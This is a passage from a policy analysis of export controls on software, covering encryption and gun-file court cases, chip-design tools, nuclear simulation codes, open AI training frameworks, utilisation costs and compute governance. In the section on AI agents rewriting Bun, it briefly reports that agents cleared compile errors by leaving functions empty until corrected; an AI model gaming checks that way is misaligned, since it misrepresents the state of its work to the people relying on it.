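Two professors challenged the encryption rules under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and in a set of English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of them, though it later exempted the paper. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for him, by two votes to one, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

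The majority reasoned from how cryptographers use source code. They write it to state an idea precisely enough for others to test, much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protects it. A rule that makes authors get a licence before publishing is a "prior restraint", the kind of restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. It needs strict safeguards:

1. officials must decide within a short, fixed time;
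2. the applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court;
3. the government must itself go to court and prove that it may suppress the speech.

The encryption rules gave officials 90 days to decide on a license application, but the deadline no longer applied once they referred the application to the President. The rules also barred courts from reviewing a refusal.

The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority replied that a computer cannot run source code until someone has converted it into machine instructions, and that speech keeps its protection even if it has a practical function. The majority called its holding narrow and said that much software is surely not expressive. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought the rules targeted conduct, since nearly everyone who obtains encryption code wants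 to run it and only a few want to discuss it. Judge Bright, who voted with the majority, found some merit in this view and suggested that the Supreme Court should take the case.

The Justice Department asked for a rehearing, and on 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit granted one before a larger panel and withdrew its May opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed its rules first. The case went back to the district court, where Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In 2003 he lost for lack of standing, meaning he was not entitled to bring the challenge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. People still cite *Bernstein* for the principle that code is speech, but the appeal opinion is no longer binding precedent.

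Peter Junger's case produced a more durable ruling. Junger taught a law course on computers in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department ruled that four of his five programs needed a licence, although he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code. A district judge upheld the rules, reasoning that code is mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it with a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate.

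That protection has limits. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, a judge considers what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The judges added that national security can outweigh free speech, but the evidence before them did not settle whether it did here. They sent the case back to the lower court to consider the relaxed rules.

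### Printable gun files

The same questions came up again in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down while it considered whether the arms rules applied. The group complied, but file-sharing sites already had copies.

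Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the next year the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to let it put the files back online while the case continued. Two of the three judges reasoned that waiting would only delay the group, whereas nobody could recall the files if they were released and the government later won. They did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the files. The third judge thought the restriction was plainly an unlawful prior restraint.

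In 2018 the government reversed its position and settled with the group, agreeing to allow publication. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement on grounds of administrative procedure. In 2020 responsibility for most such files passed to BIS, which wrote the exception for machine-ready gun files into the EAR. The states challenged that change too, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit let it go ahead because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision to move items off the arms list. After six years of litigation, the federal courts had not settled whether the export rules on gun files violated the First Amendment.

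Defense Distributed could not offer the files freely on its own site for most of that time, but people who wanted them used copies posted elsewhere. Better designs also became available. In 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for a semi-automatic carbine that requires no commercially made gun parts.

### How a court might treat a ban on publishing training software

A researcher who challenged a ban on publishing training software would start from Bernstein's reasoning, even though the opinion has no legal force. Engineers publish training code alongside papers and read one another's code to see exactly how a method works. TorchTitan was written to be read this way. If BIS required a licence before publication, the rule could well lack the same safeguards, because the 2018 Act still exempts BIS from ordinary judicial review. The researcher would then cite Junger to ask how the ban would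 directly reduce any harm. Rival laboratories already have Megatron-LM, and taking it off a website would not delete their copies.

The government would reply that it was regulating a tool and leaving the ideas alone. Researchers could still publish papers on how to split a model across chips. Most organisations that download Megatron-LM want to run it, and Judge Nelson made the same point about encryption software. The government could also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order forbidding a magazine to post a program that unlocked DVDs, even though many other websites carried the program. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law-school study of the 2018 Act, argues that judges are also reluctant to second-guess the government on exports.

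A ban on code that has been public for years would probably fail in court, at least under Junger, because the government would struggle to show that the ban achieved anything. A rule on future versions would have a better chance. If officials had to decide within, say, 30 days and defend every refusal in court, that would answer most of the procedural objection. The Fifth Circuit's concern about irreversible publication would also be stronger for code that nobody outside the company had yet seen. This is a guess, since no appeals court has ruled on a ban of this kind.

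BIS would face another obstacle even before a court challenge. When it controls an emerging technology under the 2018 Act, it must consider whether foreign countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and says this is why few exist.

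### Chip-design software

Chip-design software was never open. Customers receive programs they can run, but not the source code. Engineers use the software to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip, simulate the circuits and check them against the factory's rules. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate the market along with the German company Siemens, whose chip-design business is largely American in origin.

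In August 2022 BIS announced a control on software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. Chipmakers were starting to use them in their most advanced products. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had already agreed on this control, though they never agreed on one for the geospatial software. BIS still had trouble defining which software the control covered, so it asked companies which features were particular to such chips and postponed the control until October.

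The rule, which had no end date, denied the software to Chinese designers of gate-all-around chips, the newest kind, unless BIS granted a licence. They could still use the same suppliers' tools for older transistor designs. Chinese factories could not make gate-all-around chips in volume, so the effect of the software rule is hard to separate from that of the controls on chipmaking equipment.

BIS went much further in late May 2025. It sent all three suppliers is-informed letters, the instrument it later used against Anthropic. The letters required an export licence for chip-design software going to China. Synopsys stopped sales and services in China, refused new orders and withdrew its financial forecast. BIS cancelled the letters at the beginning of July, as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports. By then, Chinese customers had gone about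 five weeks without new software licences or normal support.

The suppliers had a lot to lose. In 2024 China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's, and both companies' shares fell by roughly a tenth when news of the letters broke. In September 2025 Synopsys reported that quarterly revenue from ready-made circuit designs had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. It blamed the disruption in China, problems at a major customer and some of its own product decisions. Its shares fell by more than a third in a day. Cadence, which had received the same kind of letter, increased its revenue by about 20% in the quarter that included most of the cut-off. These figures don't isolate the restriction's financial effect.

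Its effect on Chinese users is even harder to measure. A complex chip takes a year or more to design, so five weeks would delay some projects but end few. Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit, so they bid up the shares of Empyrean, the largest.

The Chinese company Huawei lost most of its access to American chip-design software after BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Nearly four years later, in early 2023, it announced that it had developed tools with Chinese partners for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above. Leading factories had introduced 14-nanometre chips about eight years earlier. Later in 2023, however, Huawei sold a phone with a more advanced, 7-nanometre processor, which it may have designed with older licensed copies of the American software, unannounced Chinese tools or both.

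### How a vendor withdraws a program

A supplier can withdraw chip-design software because customers never receive a permanent, independent copy. They usually buy the right to use the program for two or three years. The supplier sends a licence file that lists the permitted features, the number of simultaneous users and the expiry date, with a digital signature to prevent alterations. The file works only on a particular server at the customer's site. When an engineer starts the program, it contacts that server and runs only if the licence has not expired and the user limit has not been reached.

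A supplier that obeys an export ban stops issuing new licence files. Existing files generally work until they expire, so a customer who renewed last month can keep using the software for years, while another may have to stop next week. The May 2025 cut-off ended before many licences would have expired.

Losing updates and support has a more immediate effect. Chip factories provide detailed models of their manufacturing process and certify particular versions of the design software for it. When a factory changes the process, designers need new versions. They also rely on the software company's engineers to find out why a design fails its checks, and a mistake that reaches the factory can cost millions of dollars. A hacker who removes the licence check from an old version still can't supply next year's update or a factory's certification.

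Even with closed software, a restriction can still fail if the seller doesn't check who its customers are. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to selling chip-design products to a Chinese military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015. The university had bought them for several years under another name.

### Nuclear simulation codes

MCNP is a program that simulates how neutrons and other particles move through matter. It follows many individual particles, choosing at random where each one collides and what happens next, and adds up the results. Engineers use it to design reactors, radiation shields and medical equipment. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed the first atomic bombs, develops MCNP and traces it to work done there in the 1940s.

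The US government controls who gets MCNP, although the program is not classified. People apply individually to a distribution centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which checks them against export rules, and they may not pass the program on. The source code is harder to get than the ready-to-run version. The controls have lasted for decades and mainly affect people in countries under US sanctions or nuclear export restrictions. But scientists at Iranian universities have published many papers that report results from MCNP, so the controls do not stop every copy.

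OpenMC does much of the same work, and anybody can download it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began writing it in 2011, and Argonne National Laboratory later became one of its main developers. The Energy Department therefore restricts one program while paying for work on the other. But the physics and the random-sampling method are in textbooks, and the measurements of how neutrons interact with different materials are also public. The department's nuclear export rules, like the EAR, exempt publicly available technology.

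A researcher who cannot get MCNP still loses a program that handles more kinds of particle than OpenMC and whose results users have compared with experiments for decades. That record matters to an engineer who has to convince a nuclear regulator that a design is safe. OpenMC started with neutrons and took most of a decade to add other major functions. Other alternatives include Serpent from Finland, TRIPOLI from France, and RMC from Tsinghua University in Beijing. A state with a serious nuclear programme can write its own program, so the restriction on MCNP mostly inconveniences smaller research groups.

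### Which restrictions worked

Chip-design software was the easiest to withhold because its suppliers kept the source code and customers depended on them continuously. Only three suppliers were important, all within reach of US law, and their customers had no equal substitute. Huawei's experience suggests that losing access to the software can set back even a rich and capable company by several years. MCNP has a central gatekeeper too, but its methods were public, so people could write replacements. For encryption and gun files, the first public upload put copies out of the government's reach, and foreign programmers and designers then improved on them.

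Open training software resembles PGP and OpenMC in the ways that matter most. Anyone may keep a copy forever, it runs without permission from the supplier, and researchers have published the methods behind it. It also resembles chip-design software, because a few mostly American companies maintain the main frameworks and users benefit from regular updates as new chips and models appear. A government could order those companies to stop publishing new versions, but developers with the source code, unlike chip designers, can make the necessary changes themselves. How expensive that would be depends on how quickly the old code becomes outdated.

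The encryption controls most clearly affected people who used whatever software came with their computers. A restriction on training software might similarly discourage small groups that want a working system without building or maintaining one. But it might not reduce the number of capable developers much, because an organisation that can pay for thousands of GPUs and the people to run them is far more able to find or write a substitute than an ordinary computer user was in 1995.

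## Could public training software be withdrawn, and what would losing it cost?

Nobody can withdraw training software that is already public. The US government could make Nvidia close the Megatron-LM repository and make American websites delete their copies, but people would still have the code on their own machines and on servers in China. Cutting off future updates would be easier. The damage would depend on how much slower training became for developers who lost the updates, and on what it would cost them to write their own.

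### When a repository closes

Most programmers manage open code with Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. Downloading a repository with Git normally copies its whole history as well as the current files, so any such copy, called a clone, can replace the original. Users can also keep their own copies, called forks, on the site that hosts the original.

Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and TorchTitan are all hosted on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility*, public forks stay up when the owner of a public repository deletes it or makes it private. If Nvidia deleted Megatron-LM, GitHub would make the oldest active public fork the new "upstream", the version to which programmers send proposed changes. If Nvidia made the repository private, GitHub would move the public forks into a separate network,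 where their owners could keep working together.

Private repositories are easier to withdraw than public ones. When the owner deletes a private repository, GitHub also deletes its private forks, and when a user loses access, GitHub deletes that user's fork. But clones on people's own computers survive, and the owner is responsible for getting former users to delete confidential material.

If Nvidia withdrew Megatron-LM, a laboratory in Shenzhen that had already cloned it could keep using its copy but would get no more updates from Nvidia. A new user would have to choose among forks without Nvidia's engineers to confirm which ones worked and were free of malicious code. A well-known university or company could remove most of this difficulty by adopting one fork and checking changes to it.

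Copies also exist outside GitHub. Hugging Face, an American site for sharing AI models, hosts a user's copy of NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM & Megatron Core*. Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, has a mirror, which is a copy updated to match the original. A US order could make Hugging Face remove its copy, but it could not make Gitee do so.

### How GitHub treats sanctioned users

US sanctions have already forced GitHub to restrict some users. In July 2019 it blocked users in Iran, Syria, Crimea and elsewhere but kept public repositories available to everyone, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019). The block was abrupt, and Tech Monitor reported that some developers lost access to private projects after months of work.

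GitHub later obtained a licence from the US Treasury to offer all its cloud services in Iran, and it generally offers them in Cuba too. Its other restrictions depend on the place or person:

- In Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk, people can use free public repositories for personal communication, but GitHub suspends private repositories and paid services.
- In North Korea, GitHub offers no service.
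- Anywhere in the world, people and organisations on US sanctions lists may lose access to the site, as may some officials of sanctioned governments.

Under the sanctions, a developer in Crimea cannot download or delete the contents of a locked private repository, although individuals with free accounts may unlock one by making it public. Developers there can still access other people's public code. A control on open training software would have to block access to public code instead.

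GitHub would also need new tools to enforce a block on particular countries, because it does not offer repository owners a way to set one. It restricts accounts based on users' locations, which it infers from evidence such as IP addresses and payment history. But people can read a public repository without an account, and they can hide their location by connecting through another country. A block might put off casual users, but a laboratory about to spend millions on a training run would find a copy.

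### Frameworks outside US control

Huawei makes the Ascend chips, a leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and publishes software for training large models on them. MindSpore is its own general-purpose framework, comparable to PyTorch. MindSpeed is a library that lets Megatron-LM run on Ascend chips. According to Ascend's *MindSpeed*, a user adds one line to Megatron-LM's training script, and the library adapts the program to the hardware. The library supports nine of Megatron-LM's main features, including tensor and pipeline parallelism, and adds Huawei's own methods for handling long texts, saving memory and speeding up communication.

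MindSpeed therefore needs a copy of Megatron-LM to work on. Ascend's installation guide, *软件安装*, gives the command for downloading one from Nvidia's GitHub page. MindSpeed still relies on this American code to divide a model among chips when Huawei's MindSpore replaces PyTorch as the framework. Ascend's *MindSpeed MindSpore介绍*, which covers that combination, includes steps for downloading Megatron-LM from the Gitee mirror, along with an adapter that gives MindSpore an interface like PyTorch's.

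Most of Huawei's customers can also keep using PyTorch through an adapter, which Ascend's *TorchNPU* describes. Huawei hosts the adapter's main copy on GitCode, another Chinese site, and only a mirror on GitHub.

Other Chinese companies have taken the same approach. The chipmaker Moore Threads publishes *MT-Megatron-LM*, an adaptation of Nvidia's software, and says it has tested it on clusters of thousands of its own chips. The search company Baidu has had its own framework, PaddlePaddle, since 2016 and used it to train its ERNIE 4.5 models. Baidu also has *Loong Megatron*, a derivative of Nvidia's software that includes a component from DeepSpeed.

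DeepSeek wrote its training framework itself and has not released all of it. In February 2025 it published several components, including DeepEP, which moves data between chips; DeepGEMM, which multiplies tables of low-precision numbers; and DualPipe, a schedule for pipeline parallelism. DeepSeek designed them for Nvidia's chips, and they rely on Nvidia's programming tools. Nvidia has since added support for DeepEP to Megatron Core, so American developers would also lose something under a block on exchanging code with China.

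PaddlePaddle is the best evidence that China could do without the American frameworks altogether. The others are independent mostly because they already have a copy of the code.

### Existing code and future updates

After a cut-off, developers would keep the existing code but lose later bug fixes, faster methods, and support for new chips and model designs. Old code often runs on a new chip from the same company, but slowly, because the fastest code relies on details of the chips, such as which number formats they handle and how they connect to each other.

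Chinese chipmakers already tolerate some delay in adopting Nvidia's updates. Ascend's MindSpeed releases from September 2025, December 2025 and March 2026 all worked with the same version of Megatron Core, 0.12.1. However, Twinkle's *NPU (Ascend) Quick Start Guide*, written for a separate training toolkit, pairs MindSpeed with the newer version 0.15.3. Moore Threads recommends one fixed version of Megatron-LM because the original changes too quickly for the company to keep up. If Nvidia's updates reached these companies six months late, their customers might hardly notice. A permanent cut-off would matter more, though its effects would build gradually.

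The updates also matter less to a developer who uses Chinese chips, because Huawei has to write the code for each new Ascend chip whatever Nvidia publishes. Updates for a new Nvidia chip are useful mainly to people who have that chip, so a government that approved that chip's sale and then withheld the software would reduce the value of an export it had just allowed.

### Utilisation in large runs

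The main measure of what a developer would lose is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, explain how software affects it, using pipeline parallelism as one example. The later groups of chips wait for the first small batch of text to reach them, and the earlier ones wait at the end. With *p* groups and *m* small batches, the idle time, as a fraction of the time the calculation itself needs, is

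(*p* − 1) / *m*.

With eight groups and eight small batches, the ratio of idle time to working time is 7/8, so the chips are idle for almost half of the elapsed time. With 64 small batches, the ratio falls to 7/64, or about 11%. Narayanan and colleagues reduced it further by giving each group several separate sets of layers, which requires more communication but raised speed by about 10%. A poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve speed, even with fast links between the servers.

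Narayanan and colleagues note that the two communication operations central to their tensor parallelism took only a few lines of code. Making everything work together on thousands of chips took far more engineering.

The reported figures have not risen steadily since then. The first paper on the software, *Megatron-LM* (2019), reports 30% of peak speed on a single GPU and 74% of that speed per chip on 512 GPUs, or about 22% of peak. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 126 trillion operations per second per chip on 2,240 GPUs and 113 trillion on 3,360, or about 40% and 36% of the 312 trillion peak. *MegaScale* (2024), from the Chinese company ByteDance, compares Megatron-LM with the company's own improved system.

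| Model | Reported by | Date | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion parameters | *Megatron-LM* | 2019 | 512 Nvidia V100 | about 22% |
| 1 trillion parameters | Narayanan and colleagues | 2021 | 3,072 Nvidia A100 | 52% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion | *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* | 2022 | 2,240–3,360 A100 | 40% falling to 36% |
| 175 billion, with Megatron-LM | *MegaScale* | 2024 | 3,072 A100 | 49% |
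| 175 billion, with ByteDance's system | *MegaScale* | 2024 | 12,288 A100 | 55% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | Meta | 2024 | up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 | 38–43% |
| Largest ERNIE 4.5 model | Baidu | 2025 | Nvidia H800 | 47% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | Huawei | 2025 | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% |
| Apertus, 70 billion | Swiss team | 2025 | up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 | just under 33% |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | Swiss team | 2026 | Nvidia GH200 | 20–33% |

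The 52% that Narayanan and colleagues reported in 2021 includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. The usual measure excludes these, which would lower the figure to about 39%. The 2022 figures probably need a similar correction. The rows also differ in model design and in whether they describe a full training run or a short test, so they cannot be used to rank the software.

ByteDance's comparison is more useful because it holds the model and the hardware constant. On 12,288 GPUs, its system reached 55% and Megatron-LM 41%, a ratio of 1.34. ByteDance had built its system on Megatron-LM, so its engineers had both kept the public code working and improved on it. Huawei reached 30% on Ascend chips, where it could not simply use Nvidia's version. Smaller tests on Ascend chips give higher numbers, up to 69% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips, but Ascend's published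 results fall to 44% for a model with 70 billion parameters on 32 chips. These tests are weak evidence of how the software would perform on thousands of chips.

### What lower utilisation would cost

Suppose a developer who lost the public frameworks could reach only 20% utilisation, where it would otherwise have reached 40%. A fall that large is pessimistic for a competent team, but it matches the worst effect of bad settings that Narayanan and colleagues found. The time a run needs is

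chip-hours = training compute ÷ (utilisation × peak speed × 3,600).

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at its peak, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ per hour at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours. If utilisation fell to 20%, the run would need about 14 million, and the extra 7 million would cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

| Training run | Chip-hours at 40% | Chip-hours at 20% | Extra cost at $2 an hour |
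|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 70,000 | 140,000 | $140,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | 14 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | 140 million | $140 million |

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses two to three times as much compute as Meta's largest Llama 3 run.

The price of $2 an hour is an assumption. DeepSeek used it for the similar H800 chip when it estimated the cost of its V3 model in December 2024. Rental prices vary with contract length and chip scarcity, and the extra cost is proportional to the rental price. At $3 an hour, for example, the extra cost for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is $21 million.

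The developer could instead pay engineers to rewrite the software. If each costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, ten engineers for a year cost $5 million and fifty cost $25 million. These are also assumptions, and how many engineers the job needs is the bigger unknown. The comparison comes out differently for each size of run:

- At 10²³ FLOP, the extra $140,000 would pay one engineer for little more than three months, so the developer would do better to accept the slower run.
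- At 10²⁵ FLOP, rewriting pays for itself in one run if ten engineers are enough. If it takes fifty, it needs two runs.
- At 10²⁶ FLOP, even the team of fifty costs less than a fifth of the chip time it saves.

A developer would choose the cheaper remedy, so losing the software could not cost it much more than a rewrite, however large the training run. A frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million in chip time at 40% utilisation, and a $25 million rewrite would add 18%. That increase would be unwelcome, but it would not keep a well-funded laboratory out of frontier training. Frontier developers also use much of their compute on experiments, which the new software would speed up too.

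Rewriting the software takes time, and spending more money cannot entirely remove the delay, but the developer can train a model in the meantime. On 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 29 days at 40% utilisation and 58 days at 20%. A laboratory could start the run at 20% immediately and have the model months before a year-long rewrite was finished.

All of this assumes that the developer has lost the existing code as well as the updates. Realistically, a developer without the latest Megatron-LM would use an older copy. If that copy reached 35% utilization and the new version reached 40%, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take an extra million chip-hours and cost $2 million more. Paying ten engineers for a year to recover that difference would cost more than it saved on one run.

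### Small groups without engineers

A small group may not be able to replace or repair withdrawn software itself, as a large laboratory could. A university department with two doctoral students cannot rewrite Megatron-LM, and perhaps could not even find out why its copy had stopped working with a new version of PyTorch. It also has less money to cover the loss, so if training took twice as much chip time, it might have to train a model half the size.

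Utilisation can also fall much lower than 20%. The Arkios project's first attempt reached 3.1%. At that rate, a run of 10²³ FLOP on H100s would take about 900,000 chip-hours and cost $1.8 million, compared with $140,000 at 40% utilisation. A group without the Arkios developers' skill at finding faults might have to pay for the slow run or give up.

Such groups could continue in other ways, such as using a Chinese fork or paying a cloud company that maintains the software for its customers. Still, a restriction would probably cost them more, relative to their budgets, than it would cost anyone else, even though they are far from being capable developers.

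### Could AI agents write a replacement?

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, have made rewriting software much less work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an example from outside AI training, the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a full year to convert the 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, by hand. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did it in 11 days under his direction.

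Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes. The first complete version produced about 16,000 errors when compiled, and at one stage the agents got rid of errors by leaving functions empty. Sumner corrected the instructions and continued until the program passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but there is some outside evidence that the result works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports on his blog that he found traces of the Rust version in a released Anthropic product.

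Sumner's agents had the complete original to translate and a test suite with about a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. A developer adapting an old copy of Megatron-LM to a new chip would be in a similar position. Someone with only research papers would have much less to work from. Bun also runs on a single computer, so the agents needed little computing power to test each change.

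Anthropic has also measured how well Claude speeds up training code. In its standard test, Claude is given code that trains a small model and must make it run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for the best model of May 2025 and about 52 times for that of April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

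A speed-up of 52 times must have started from very inefficient code. Because of the chips' theoretical peak, a run that already reaches 40% utilisation could become at most 2.5 times faster, unless the agent changed the calculation itself. The test suggests that an agent could help a small group whose code runs at something like 3% utilisation, but would help a laboratory with well-tuned software much less. The test also does not involve dividing a model across a large cluster.

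Another of Anthropic's examples is closer to the problems that large clusters cause. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and within about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. The example is limited as evidence because Anthropic chose to publish its own success and the system was already running. But finding faults in a live cluster is the kind of expert work that the Apertus team needed most.

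The nearest thing to a training framework written by AI agents is much weaker. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from Nvidia that does some of PyTorch's work. Agents wrote it in about two months. People set the goals and priorities but did not review individual changes. The core has about 63,500 lines of code, and the agents wrote almost as many lines of tests.

VibeTensor trained three small models successfully, but took between 1.7 and 6.2 times as long as PyTorch. On four GPUs it processed only about 1.7 times as many examples per second as on one. Xu and colleagues blame part of the slowness on what they call a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that are reasonable on their own work badly together. One safety lock, for instance, made separate calculations wait for each other and left fast code idle. In another fault, the program reused memory it had not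 cleared, which spoiled training only after many steps. Xu and colleagues advise against using VibeTensor in production and do not claim it is a full system for distributed training.

VibeTensor dates from January 2026, and agents have improved since, so its speed is a poor guide to what they could do now. *VibeServe*, published in May 2026, describes agents that start from an empty repository and build software for running finished models, which is an easier task than training them. The user must also supply a working reference and a script that checks the results against it.

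None of these projects tested agent-written training software on thousands of chips. Some faults, such as network congestion, appear only at that scale, so an agent cannot find them by testing on one server. At the price used above, an hour-long test on 4,096 H100s costs about $8,000, so a hundred would cost about $800,000. A developer planning a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could afford that, but it would also need access to the cluster, and each failed test would delay the real run. Agents therefore reduce the cost of writing the code far more than the cost of checking that it works.

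Companies that sell coding agents might also refuse to help write a replacement. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's usefulness for building frontier language models, including for work on distributed training systems, according to documentation that Willison quotes. A developer could use another company's agent or an open-weight coding model instead. The limit might slow the work, but the developer could still start from its old copy of Megatron-LM.

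## Is compute easier to control than training software?

Compute is easier to control than training software, mainly because AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI on the four properties introduced earlier, and compute scored high on all of them. Algorithms, a category in which they include source code, scored low or medium. The last column below applies the same scale to published training software such as Megatron-LM. It scores lower than algorithms in general because some algorithms are still secret.

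| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Published training software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Low | Close to none |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Medium | Medium for updates, low for existing copies |

Large numbers of working chips are hard to hide. A supercomputer with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage, and it needs a large building, a grid connection and permits. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

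Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, however. Most large data centres do ordinary computing, and a determined state could build one underground. To learn who is training a model, an authority needs operators to report on their customers, which raises privacy problems. Training software would still be far harder to track, since a copy of Megatron-LM fits on a memory stick and uses no power until somebody runs it.

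Whoever holds a chip can exclude a user by disconnecting the chip. Only one developer can use a chip at a time, so a government that allocates chips to one project withholds them from others. Code has neither property because people can copy it freely. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". They also worry that rules on information handicap people who obey them, while foreign rivals and law-breakers continue as before.

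### Who makes an AI chip

An American company, usually Nvidia, designs the chip and sends the design to a factory. For most advanced AI chips, the factory belongs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that come mostly from two South Korean companies and one American one. Other companies build the chips into servers, and data centre operators install them.

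Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the data centre GPU market at over 90%. In 2020, TSMC did about 90% of the contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips. These figures are several years old, and Nvidia now has stronger competition from Google and AMD, but TSMC makes their AI chips too. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, because the EUV machines used to make advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

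The US government can restrict sales by the foreign companies in this chain through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule gives BIS authority over some products made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if they come from American technology, software or equipment. Chip factories rely on all three, so BIS can require TSMC to obtain a licence before it supplies a Chinese customer. In December 2024 BIS extended the principle to foreign chip-making machines that contain any American chip, and it told exporters to presume that every foreign chip-making machine contains one.

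The few maintainers of open training software can't control their users the way chip suppliers can. A Chinese laboratory that wants 10,000 more chips needs someone to make them, but it can copy Megatron-LM itself as many times as it likes.

### Flynn's case for controlling equipment

Flynn reached a similar conclusion in February 2020, before the United States had any controls aimed at AI chips. He considered AI software, algorithms, datasets, chips and chipmaking equipment, and recommended new controls only on the equipment.

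His case against controlling general-purpose AI software starts from the machinist's shop, whose owners have no reason to guard it. Companies that sell expensive closed software do try to stop piracy, and they often fail. The companies behind the open frameworks would have to start restricting software they had been working to spread, after researchers around the world already had it.

Flynn also thought such a control would damage the country imposing it. American programmers share and improve code on the internet, so an export restriction would hinder them as well as foreigners. He compared the result to American researchers posting encyclopedias to one another while everyone else used Wikipedia. Small companies would struggle most with the paperwork, at a time when the Chinese government was planning to spend billions on its own AI industry. Foreign researchers might go elsewhere, a concern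 for Silicon Valley, where more than half of technology workers were immigrants. Flynn also expected the rules to sour relations between the government and AI researchers, who were already wary of it. Google had recently withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its employees protested.

He accepted controls on finished applications, such as software for surveillance, but thought that existing rules mostly covered them.

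Flynn assumed that any model built with training software would serve a single narrow purpose. That fairly described most AI in early 2020, but it is now out of date. A large language model does many things, some of them dangerous, so a government has a stronger reason to care about training software than it did then, although restricting access to the software is no easier.

Chipmaking equipment was different because few companies could make it, and almost all of them were in democratic countries. American companies had 47% of the world market, Japanese companies 30% and Dutch companies 17%. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, cost $116 million each. Only one company made them, and it produced a few dozen a year. Flynn thought China would find these machines very hard to copy, steal or smuggle. Without them, it would have to keep buying chips from the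 United States and its partners, which could attach conditions to the sales.

He warned against controlling chips before the equipment used to make them. If China could buy the equipment but not the chips, it would build its own factories and stop needing foreign chips. His example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. Export controls prevented Intel from supplying it with Xeon processors, so its builders used Chinese-designed chips, possibly made with imported equipment. TaihuLight was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years, and Chinese chip designers earned hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

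### Did the controls on chips backfire?

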